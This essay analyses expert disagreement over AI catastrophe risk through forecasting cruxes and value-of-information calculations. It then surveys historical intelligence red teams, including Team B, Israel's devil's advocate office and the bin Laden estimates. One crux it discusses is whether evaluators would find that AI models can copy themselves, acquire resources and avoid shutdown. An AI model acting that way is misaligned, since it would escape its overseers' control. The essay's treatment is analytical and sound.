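One sceptic worked out the principle behind the study's calculations while discussing their own forecast on a call. They thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried, and raised the forecast tenfold.

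Applied to a crux, the rule says that a person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they would make after each answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. Call today's probability of catastrophe p, and the probability that the crux happens q. If the forecast would become p₁ when the crux happens and p₀ when it doesn't, then:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

A crux is useful to someone if p₁ and p₀ are far apart and neither answer is a foregone conclusion. Value of information combines the two. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as:

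value of information = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) measures uncertainty. It is zero for an event that is certain to happen or certain not to, and highest for one with a 50% chance. Value of information is therefore a person's current uncertainty minus the uncertainty they expect to have once they know the answer to the crux. Dividing it by H(p), their current uncertainty, gives the share of that uncertainty they expect the crux to remove, which is 100% if the answer would leave them certain.

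Value of discrimination compares two people. If their probabilities are a and b, Rosenberg and colleagues' measure of their disagreement works out as:

D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

This is what each person would gain in accuracy, on a logarithmic score, by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, added together. It treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as larger than the difference between 20.1% and 21%, which suits a debate in which half the participants have forecasts near zero. The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement to expect after the crux resolves:

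value of discrimination = D(a, b) − r × D(a₁, b₁) − (1 − r) × D(a₀, b₀)

The two people may disagree about how likely the crux is, so r combines their probabilities using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should end up closer together, and a negative result means they should end up further apart.

Suppose a worried person and a sceptic hold these views:

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
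|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Chance that the crux happens | 80% | 10% | |
| Catastrophe, if it happens | 29% | 5.5% | 23.5 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 9% | 0.5% | 8.5 points |

Both people's forecasts are consistent, since 0.8 × 29 + 0.2 × 9 = 25 and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Resolving the crux should remove about 4% of the worried person's uncertainty and 11% of the sceptic's. Their odds on the crux are 4 to 1 and 1 to 9, so the compromise is 2 to 3, or 40%. The expected gap between their forecasts after the crux is resolved is therefore 0.4 × 23.5 + 0.6 × 8.5 = 14.5 points. By the logarithmic measure, their disagreement should fall by 60%.

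This is an excellent crux because the gap between their forecasts narrows whatever happens. But each expects only the other's forecast to change on average. The worried person expects their own forecast to average 25% and the sceptic's to rise to 4.5%, while the sceptic expects their own to average 1% and the worried person's to fall to 11%.

### Why both sides must disagree about the crux

If the two people gave the crux the same probability, they could not expect it to bring them closer. With a shared q, the expected gap is:

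q × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − q) × (a₀ − b₀) = [q × a₁ + (1 − q) × a₀] − [q × b₁ + (1 − q) × b₀] = a − b

Each bracket equals that person's forecast today, so the expected gap equals the present one. If one answer brings the forecasts closer, the other must push them apart by enough to cancel this out on average. The logarithmic measure does not help because it is convex, so its average over the two answers can be higher than its value today but never lower.

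In the example, suppose both people gave the crux a 40% chance and would react to each answer as before. The worried person would then start at 17% and the sceptic at 2.5%. Their gap would be 14.5 points now and, on average, still 14.5 points after they learned the answer. So 9.5 of the original 24 points came from disagreeing about whether the crux would happen, and learning the answer should remove those points.

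A question that could bring two people's forecasts closer together must matter to both, and they must already disagree about the answer. The need for disagreement makes such questions much harder to find. Sceptics with forecasts near zero also cannot consistently think that a large increase in their forecast is likely. For example, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%.

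The best shared crux in the study was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant (121 pairs) and illustrated the median result with two people they call Blake and Yael.

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
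|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, today | 22.9% | 0.2% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the METR finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Catastrophe, if METR finds this | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

With a compromise probability of 22% for the METR finding, the logarithmic measure of Yael and Blake's disagreement should fall by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap afterwards at 21.48 points, but they appear to have simply taken 5.35% off the original gap. Weighting the two possible gaps by their probabilities gives 21.7 points, a fall of one point. Nearly all of that fall comes from using 22% where Yael would use 31.5%. If the finding does come, Yael and Blake will be further apart than before. They should converge only if years pass without it and Yael becomes less worried.

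### What would change people's minds

The table gives the groups' median results for some of the cruxes. The last column is the expected change in disagreement for the median pair.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% | falls 5.35% |
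| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% | falls 0.57% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of AI risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% | rises 10.33% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% | rises 1.95% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | falls 0.09% |

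Each group would learn most from finding out that people like themselves had changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants assumed people they trust would move only in response to strong new evidence, and were not planning simply to copy their peers. That assumption is reasonable, but a change of mind is a poor crux because it does not specify what the evidence would be. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers completely, so if those researchers do not become less worried, the concerned group will become more worried and the gap between the groups will grow.

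Some pairs of participants would converge more than the medians suggest. The METR question should remove 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Flint and Riley, mostly because Flint gave the finding a 1% chance and Riley gave it 55%. Anyone designing another collaboration might do better to choose pairs like this than to recruit two opposing camps. Several cruxes together might also explain more of the disagreement than one does, but the researchers didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations. Adding up the individual effects would count the same evidence more than once, since an AI that can evade shutdown is also more likely to have other worrying abilities.

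Economic growth was a surprisingly poor crux, given how often people argue about whether AI will transform the economy. One longer-range question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%, so the question seemed promising. But learning the answer was expected to increase the disagreement between the groups. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign of powerful and dangerous AI, and others as a sign that humans had learned to control it.

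### Whether people update as they predict

All these calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and there is some evidence that they don't. In the concerned group's ten-minute forecasts, the median probability of catastrophe if AI caused two escalating disasters by 2030 was 37%. After they had thought about essentially the same question for about an hour, it was 17%, so an event that had seemed alarming now seemed reassuring. Perhaps some participants had realised that a disaster could provoke a strong response, but one still put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if the disasters happened, and another put it at 6%.

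The concerned group also expected new policies to affect their forecasts only slightly. Yet during the study, three of them lowered their forecasts because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously, and one of the three halved theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge this inconsistency. They also found that many of the cruxes' rankings could easily have been different with a different 11 people in each group. The 5% figure suggests that the effect was small, but the exact number is uncertain.

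*CruxBench* measures how forecasts change when a crux resolves instead of relying on stated intentions. Dai and colleagues asked eight AI models to suggest cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. They compared the average market price in the 24 hours before each crux resolved with the average in the 24 hours after. Each crux resolves only one way, so this comparison cannot reveal the value of a single crux, but averaging over many cruxes gives an unbiased estimate of their value for each model.

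Finding informative questions was hard for AI too. More capable models did better, but even the best tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline based on random timing. Newer models may do better. The method requires an actively traded market and an answer within months, so it could test cruxes for AI progress much more easily than cruxes for extinction, where a market could never pay the winners.

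### What has happened since

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

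On AI, both groups expected too little, and superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
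| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because rapid progress in language models drove all of them. The evidence still favours the experts, by a ratio much closer to what a single outcome would give.

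The results also bear on an objection to the tournament's sample. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that gloomy people are more likely to study catastrophes and so become experts on them. Their work gives them little feedback on whether they are too pessimistic, whereas superforecasters learn from their mistakes on ordinary questions. This could explain why participants who worried about AI also tended to worry more about engineered pandemics.

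The selection effect is plausible, but superforecasters misjudged AI despite the feedback. The experts were also not pessimistic about everything. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

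None of this shows whose estimate of extinction to trust. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

At least one of the 2023 cruxes seems to have come true already. The crux was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's solution of September 2026 appears to meet that condition, although under the rules a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers decides. The sceptics had thought this outcome more likely than the concerned group did, giving it a 20% chance compared with 10%.

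Based on their own forecasts, hardly any of the 22 participants should now change their view of the danger. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such a problem and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics' median was 0.12% if AI solved it and 0.10% if it didn't. Asking the same people to forecast again would show whether they predicted their own reactions better than they predicted the mathematics.

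## Team B: the outside review of US estimates of Soviet forces in 1976

A red team challenges a conclusion that an organisation is about to act on, so it can do more good and more harm than the participants in those studies, who could change only their own forecasts. In 1976 the US government showed outside critics its secret data on Soviet nuclear forces and asked them to write a rival to the official estimate. The critics became known as Team B, although they worked in three separate panels. Most of the documents are now public, and historians know far more about the Soviet forces than either side did at the time.

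### Why the President's advisers wanted a rival estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative analysis that US intelligence agencies produce, and it usually includes a forecast. Until 1973, a small Office of National Estimates wrote these reports. It collected the agencies' views, pushed for a consensus and put any remaining dissents in footnotes, according to *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini 2022), a history based on archival records. One estimate each year covered the Soviet forces that could attack the United States.

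US estimates of Soviet missile forces had been badly wrong in both directions. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter by Garthoff, a former State Department official, gives the figures. In December 1957 analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but it had 1,371. Even the Air Force, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, had predicted only 600 to 900. The analysts who guessed too low had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, and that a few hundred would be enough. Garthoff points out that this was an odd mistake, because the United States also wanted deterrence and was deploying more than 1,000.

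Some of the pressure for different estimates came from people who needed a particular answer. In 1969 the Nixon administration was trying to persuade Congress to pay for missile defences, and pressed analysts to say that a new Soviet missile carried several separately aimed warheads. The analysts refused, and their view of the missile proved correct. But after the defence secretary objected, the director of central intelligence, Richard Helms, deleted a judgment that the Soviets could not expect to attack without suffering unacceptable retaliation. The State Department put it back as a dissent.

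The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders including the physicist Edward Teller, thought the estimates were still too complacent. In August 1975 it asked President Ford for "competitive analysis", in which a second group would study the same evidence. According to the notes to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told Ford that the board was "overdoing the strategic estimate a bit", though he agreed that the estimates could be better. William Colby, then director of central intelligence, held the board off because that year's estimate was already under way. His successor, George Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976, when Ford faced a challenge from Republicans who opposed détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow.

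### Twelve rules and three panels

In a *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* to Bush, Leo Cherne set out 12 rules. Each outside panel would see all the information on its subject that the official estimators, the "A Team", could see. The panels and the A Team would write their drafts separately, to the same deadline, and only then exchange them. They would meet, revise their drafts if they wished, and comment on each other's in writing. Cherne insisted twice that these discussions must not aim at compromise or consensus. He wanted each side to defend its use of the evidence to people who knew that evidence equally well. Bush would issue the official estimate as usual and send the panels' reports with it to selected readers.

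The review was carefully designed. The critics had the same data as the people they were criticising, which few critics of AI companies have, and each side recorded its view in a separate draft before hearing the other's. But the review had no arbiter, and neither side had to say what evidence would count against its view.

One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet intercontinental missiles, a second studied defences against low-flying aircraft, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives. Under the rules, Bush chose the members in consultation with a committee of the board. Board members took an active part, so the people who had complained about the estimates helped choose the reviewers. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the objectives panel. Its members included Paul Nitze, a veteran official and well-known critic of arms control negotiations with Moscow, and Daniel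 Graham, who had formally complained about the estimates as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

Cherne's letter asked for "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments" of what the Soviets were doing. The objectives panel's report, which the State Department later published as *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), described a narrower task of finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested. No panel had the task of examining the case that they were less ambitious and threatening.

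### Two useful arguments and one stand-off

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) is the fullest contemporary assessment, based on documents and interviews with both sides. It found that the two technical panels and the analysts argued and listened to each other, and that the panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". The objectives panel also made some useful technical criticisms, but there was little give and take on broader questions. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate opponents. The panel also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although its agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the new one.

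The subject probably mattered as much as the people. Missile accuracy is a physical quantity that analysts could learn about from flight tests. But Bush wrote in a covering *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence* in January 1977 that "very little hard evidence is available" on Soviet objectives for strategic forces.

The analysts could learn from satellites and radar what weapons the Soviets had, but not what they were for. The objectives panel thought the analysts had filled this gap by "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. According to the panel, the analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted their missiles mainly for deterrence because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. They then explained each new weapon separately as a modest step and missed their combined effect. The panel argued that if the analysts had paid more attention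 to Soviet doctrine, they would have seen a country preparing to fight and win a nuclear war if one came. It thought the danger might peak between 1980 and 1983.

The charge of mirror-imaging had some merit. Garthoff, who thinks very little of the panel, finds the same fault in earlier estimates. In 1960, analysts expected the Soviet Union to stop at about 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, partly because they themselves cared most about missiles that could reach the United States. The number rose to 709. Targets in Europe and Asia mattered to Soviet planners because American bases there were close to Soviet borders.

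But showing that analysts have projected their own assumptions onto Soviet leaders does not reveal what those leaders thought. On that question, the panel tended to choose the most alarming possibility. For example, it worried that the Soviets might have a way to detect submarines without listening for them. US intelligence had found no sign of such a programme, and the panel treated even that as ominous. Finding the programme would also have confirmed its fears, so no evidence on this point could have counted against the panel's view.

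### What changed in the official estimate

On 26 December 1976 the *New York Times* carried a claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". The Senate committee said this was incorrect. The wording had become more alarmed, but it had been moving that way for years, as Garthoff's quotations show:

| Estimate | Main text on Soviet aims | Dissent by military intelligence |
|---|---|---|
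| 1973 | At least parity with the US, and a margin of superiority if possible | |
| 1974 | Leaders may not have decided between parity and clear superiority | The Soviets foresee a decisive shift in their favour |
| 1976 | Leaders hope their forces will give them more freedom of action abroad, and want to come out of any war better off than the US | The Soviets consider it possible to fight a nuclear war and dominate afterwards |
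| 1979 | Approximate parity and mutual deterrence | The Soviets may now believe they are superior |

The main text of the 1976 estimate was close to the military services' 1974 dissent. By then the services had moved further in the same direction, and the State Department dissented in the opposite one. Three years later the main text had largely moved back, in a version that Bush's successor partly wrote.

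Much of the change would probably have happened without Team B. Pulcini notes that the 1975 estimate already discussed Soviet intentions and gave dissenters more room, partly because of the board's complaints. The panel acknowledged that the estimates of the previous two years had become "more realistic". Garthoff thinks Team B had little direct effect beyond encouraging the Air Force and making some of the CIA's statements about Soviet objectives more equivocal. Where later estimates of particular weapons seemed to follow the panel's advice, he attributes the change to new evidence. The CIA had started to re-examine Soviet civil defence before the panel's criticism, and it raised its estimates of Soviet missile accuracy after flight tests in late 1977 and early 1978.

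The rules required the A Team to finish a draft before it saw any of the panels' work. Comparing that draft with the final text would separate the review's effect from the existing trend, which comparing one year's estimate with the next cannot do.

The dispute also affected the form of the next estimate, which dealt with Soviet objectives as a whole. Bush told readers that its purpose was to help them understand the argument, "rather than to resolve it". The estimate presented two views. One was that Soviet leaders considered a war-winning superiority practical and expected to get closer to it within ten years. The other was that they had no realistic hope of it and took advantages where they could. All the agencies agreed that the Soviets recognised mutual deterrence as a fact but had never accepted mutual assured destruction as a doctrine. Presenting both views was more honest than forcing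 a consensus, but the estimate did not tell readers which agencies held which view, or how likely anybody thought each was.

### The leaks and the argument over bias

Details of the exercise leaked to the press several times while it was under way, and the Senate committee could not establish who had leaked them. The public got a garbled, one-sided version of an argument whose evidence was still secret. Some board members who had pushed for the exercise were also helping to organise what became the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente and arms control.

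Opinion in Washington moved toward the panel's view. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote in 1978 that its view of Soviet ambitions had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment* later asked whether the panel had contributed to the American military build-up of the 1980s. It may have, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the election of Ronald Reagan are more obvious causes. Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff and asked what the CIA had done with the report, but Garthoff says the administration did not pursue the matter.

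The Senate committee concluded that outside review of the estimates was legitimate and should continue. It objected mainly that the panel on Soviet objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so "the outcome of the exercise was predetermined". It wanted future panels to be broadly representative and the authorities to supervise them more strictly. It also rejected the description of the exercise as hawkish outsiders against dovish officials, because the official side included the armed services and held a wide range of views. Senator Gary Hart went further, calling the experiment "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker.

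Moynihan thought the complaint about bias missed the purpose of the exercise. The board wanted to know why earlier estimates had been too low, so it made sense to ask people who had disagreed with them. He suggested that a similar experiment in 1962 would have used strategists who had doubted the "missile gap", the Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist. This is a good defence of one-sided criticism, including the use of devil's advocates, provided readers know that they are getting the case for one side. The panel, however, had called its report "a responsible, non-partisan evaluation", and newspaper readers could not check that description.

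Pipes defended the panel in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, published in *Commentary* in 1986. He described the panel as part of a wider change in American strategic thinking, away from mutual assured destruction and towards the idea that a country should prepare to prevail in a nuclear war. This claim about the panel's influence has some merit. The vice-chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which by then coordinated the estimates, sent the article to all its officers and called it "worth reading".

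Pulcini's reassessment is less critical of the experiment than of the panel. Officials had been discussing alternative estimates since the 1960s, and a 1971 review for Nixon had recommended more competition in interpreting evidence, although historians have usually treated Team B as an attempt to appease opponents of arms control. Analysts did not simply dismiss the result. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, an internal draft from February 1977, asked whether it might be "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". According to another memo, which the CIA has since released, a follow-up study would probably have to include outside scholars. President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and Pulcini says the Senate study prevented a repeat of the exercise.

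### Who was closer to the truth

The Senate committee declined to judge which side had been right about the Soviet Union. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. Moynihan likewise thought the objective standard was how well each side explained and predicted events. Both men expected Team B to do well by that standard, but it did badly. The table compares some claims in the objectives panel's report with what Garthoff says happened.

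| Team B in 1976 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | It had 235 |
| It would field a mobile system for shooting down missiles | It did not |
| The official draft was wrong to expect only a small force of SS-16 mobile missiles | It deployed none |
| It might upgrade its SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | It upgraded none |
| The needs of the civilian economy were unlikely to limit its strategic forces | Its leaders had just cut the growth of military spending, and did not raise it again for nine years |
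| Within ten years its leaders might expect to be strong enough to challenge vital Western interests directly | By then Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing radical disarmament |

Most of these outcomes do not depend on Garthoff's opinion, though he plainly dislikes the panel's politics. The last row is less decisive because the panel wrote only that Soviet leaders "may well expect" such superiority, without giving a probability, and what leaders privately expected is hard to establish. Garthoff knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war. According to the History News Network's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, a 1995 study for the US government found that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated Moscow's fear of an American first strike. The former officials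 interviewed had reason to describe their old government as defensive. Still, Soviet leaders had heard in a 1972 exercise that an American attack would kill 80 million people, which is unlikely to have made them more confident of winning.

The CIA and the other agencies did not do well either. From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. Of 17 new or improved weapons, ten arrived later than analysts expected and one arrived earlier. From 1978 to 1985, even the low end of their range for Soviet warheads was always too high. They also thought that Soviet military spending was growing by 4% or 5% a year from 1976, until a re-analysis in 1982 put the figure at about 2%. Over seven years, annual growth of 4.5% compounds to 36%, compared with 15% for annual growth of 2%.

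The board was right that the 1960s estimates of Soviet forces were too low, but by the time it acted, newer estimates were too high, and raising them further could only make them worse. Most AI forecasts of recent years have predicted slower progress than actually occurred. Appointing only reviewers who expect rapid progress in response would carry the same risk of correcting a bias that has already reversed.

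Team B had overestimated the accuracy of the two main new Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19. After the flight tests of 1977 and 1978, the official figures moved close to Team B's, and analysts concluded that the Soviets would be able to destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos by 1980 or 1981. This "window of vulnerability" dominated arguments about defence in those years. In 1983 analysts realised that they had read too much into the tests, and they later moved the date to the early 1990s. New data had led the two sides to agree on a wrong estimate, and Garthoff could find no political pressure behind the agreement.

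A review can therefore change an official conclusion, or later seem vindicated by one, without bringing anyone closer to the truth. Garthoff thinks the government needed a "more imaginative and far-seeing 'Team C'" in 1976. Team B and the CIA argued about how quickly Soviet power was growing and what Moscow would do with it, but the Soviet Union was getting weaker within the ten years their estimates covered.

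## Red teams and devil's advocates in later intelligence work

Team B was a single exercise, requested by people who already thought the official estimates were too complacent. Israel and the United States have also tried to make dissent routine by giving someone the job of arguing against the prevailing view, whatever it is. Israel created a permanent devil's-advocate office after the 1973 war. The United States began requiring alternative analysis after its agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

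### An office whose job is to disagree

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, the Israeli intelligence services had enough signs to warn of the attack but gave no warning. According to the Brookings Institution's *The fog of certainty*, they were relying on a preconception, later called "the concept", that Arab states would not start a war they could not win. A state commission investigated, and on its recommendation military intelligence set up an office called Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "on the contrary".

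*Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser 2007) describes how the office worked. Its officers criticised the analysis departments' assessments and wrote papers arguing the opposite. They also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. Their memos went directly to the director of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers, so a department could not suppress criticism of its own work.

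Any analyst could also write a "different opinion" memo disputing their department's conclusions, and senior officers were not supposed to hold it against them. Few did. Kuperwasser, who helped lead the organisation as head of its research division until 2006, suggests that the official assessments may already have included their opinions. Analysts may also have doubted that dissent was as safe as their superiors said.

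### Four warnings in September 2023

By 2023 the office had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). Even so, its head warned four times in the three weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The officer sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, gave a speech on the 26th, and repeated the argument in front of the head of military intelligence on the 27th, according to a television report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

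This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote in December, after the attack, but the notes would have been hard to invent because so many people had received them. A bigger gap is that there is no count of the office's false alarms. Requiring an office to oppose the consensus makes it safer to dissent, but it also makes the dissent easier to ignore, because readers know that such an office will sometimes be right by luck. Suppose they think an attack has a 2% chance, and that the office would send such a warning 90% of the time if an attack were coming and 60% of the time if it were not. The warning should then raise their estimate only to 3%.

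That cannot be the whole explanation, because people with no such duty were ignored too. A sergeant in signals intelligence wrote to senior officers that Hamas had been practising a plan for a large-scale assault. Israel had captured the plan and code-named it Jericho Wall. A lieutenant colonel answered the sergeant's warnings with "It sounds imaginary to me." Border sentries reported people with maps examining the fence and digging, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial for talking "nonsense".

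All these warnings contradicted a new "concept". The army said it had wrongly assumed that Hamas was neither interested in a large-scale war nor preparing for one, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger devil's-advocate staff would have changed any minds. No senior leader is known to have asked for a sceptical look at the evidence on Gaza until the chief of staff did so in the early hours of 7 October.

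The office did what its founders had intended, but decision-makers apparently did not have to answer it. If they had replied in writing with a probability of attack and the signs that would raise it, their reply would have shown whether the warning had changed anyone's mind. It might also have made the sentries' reports harder to dismiss.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says*, the army has since chosen a different remedy. It will prepare for what its enemies can do rather than for what it thinks they intend. Its safety will then depend less on forecasts of intent, which Team B and the CIA also found hardest. But preparing for everything an enemy could do is expensive, and armies misjudge capabilities too. Before the attack, Israeli officials expected any invasion from Gaza to involve only a few dozen fighters. Roll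 notes in *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel?* that Israel only partly adopted the recommendations of earlier reviews, and that none led to far-reaching reform.

### Why American managers resisted

The 1973 war embarrassed American analysts as well. On the day it began, the CIA reported in a bulletin that neither side seemed bent on starting hostilities. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, traces the response through declassified memos. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus. His staff, led by future Team B member Daniel Graham, tried devil's advocates three times and then asked senior managers whether to make them permanent.

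Most managers opposed it. They thought people playing a part would drift towards extreme positions, and that everyone would know they were acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the analysts had no reason to believe. George Carver, who supervised the national estimates, said that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

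Richard Shryock, who had led the review of the 1973 failure, thought the devil's advocate's job was to help the analysts, not to give their readers a rival conclusion. Specialists who read every report and talk mostly to each other can miss something an outsider notices. But to help, the advocate has to be involved before the analysts settle on a conclusion, and several managers thought ordinary colleagues could do the job at that stage.

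Colby's staff also observed that the managers were most willing to accept the forms of challenge least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 the staff proposed a compromise in which an advocate would work only on papers that were unusually important, controversial, or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

Permanent arrangements came only after much worse failures. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA's director ordered the creation of a "Red Cell" to write memos that would provoke thought without claiming to be authoritative. A 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to conduct alternative analysis. The commission on the intelligence errors about Iraq wanted contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome", but said they should not always argue for the more alarming view, which Team B had done. Since 2007,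 official standards have required analysts to include alternatives where appropriate.

Marchio, who used to evaluate intelligence reports for the government, calls the Red Cell a success, but his evidence is mainly that it exists and that other agencies have created similar groups. He does not compare the accuracy of estimates the Red Cell challenged with the accuracy of those it didn't.

### Was Osama bin Laden in the compound?

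In early 2011 the CIA was watching a large compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Its officers had followed a man there who they thought had once been bin Laden's courier. The man had said in a phone call that he was "with the same people as before". The evidence that bin Laden lived in the compound was circumstantial, and it could have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or some other rich recluse.

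*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) uses journalists' accounts to reconstruct the estimates President Obama heard. The lowest came from a red team told to question the evidence.

| Who | Probability that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team that was looking for him | 95% |
| Most people at a meeting in March | about 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
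| Red team | 40% (30% in some accounts) |
| Obama | about 50% |

Obama found the range unhelpful and complained that his advisers were giving him "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Friedman and Zeckhauser think he gave the low estimates too much weight, or fell back on 50% as people often do when a question seems complicated. Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, argues that Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing, and was not stating a probability. According to WUSF (2014), a week after the raid Obama called it "a 55-45 situation" and immediately explained that nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there, which seems to fit Kay's reading better.

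The red team's doubts did not stop the raid, but they may still have affected Obama's view of the odds. Any effect on his decision would depend on the probability of success he required. If 35% was enough, he would have ordered the raid at 50%, 69% or 80%. If he needed 60%, he would have ordered it at 69% but not at 50%. Finding bin Laden there does not show that the red team reasoned badly, because that outcome favours a forecaster who said 95% over one who said 40% by only about 2.4 to 1.

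### Averaging the estimates

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that when someone has to act immediately, a range of probabilities is equivalent to a single number. If one urn has 40% red marbles, another has 80%, and you can't tell them apart, your chance of drawing a red marble is ½ × 40% + ½ × 80% = 60%. If you have two estimates instead of two urns, and you find the 80% estimate twice as credible as the 40% one, the answer is about 67%. Anyone who uses a lower number because the situation feels uncertain is contradicting their own view of how credible the estimates are. The consequences of a failed raid are a good reason to be cautious about launching one, but they should not change the probability that bin Laden is at the site.

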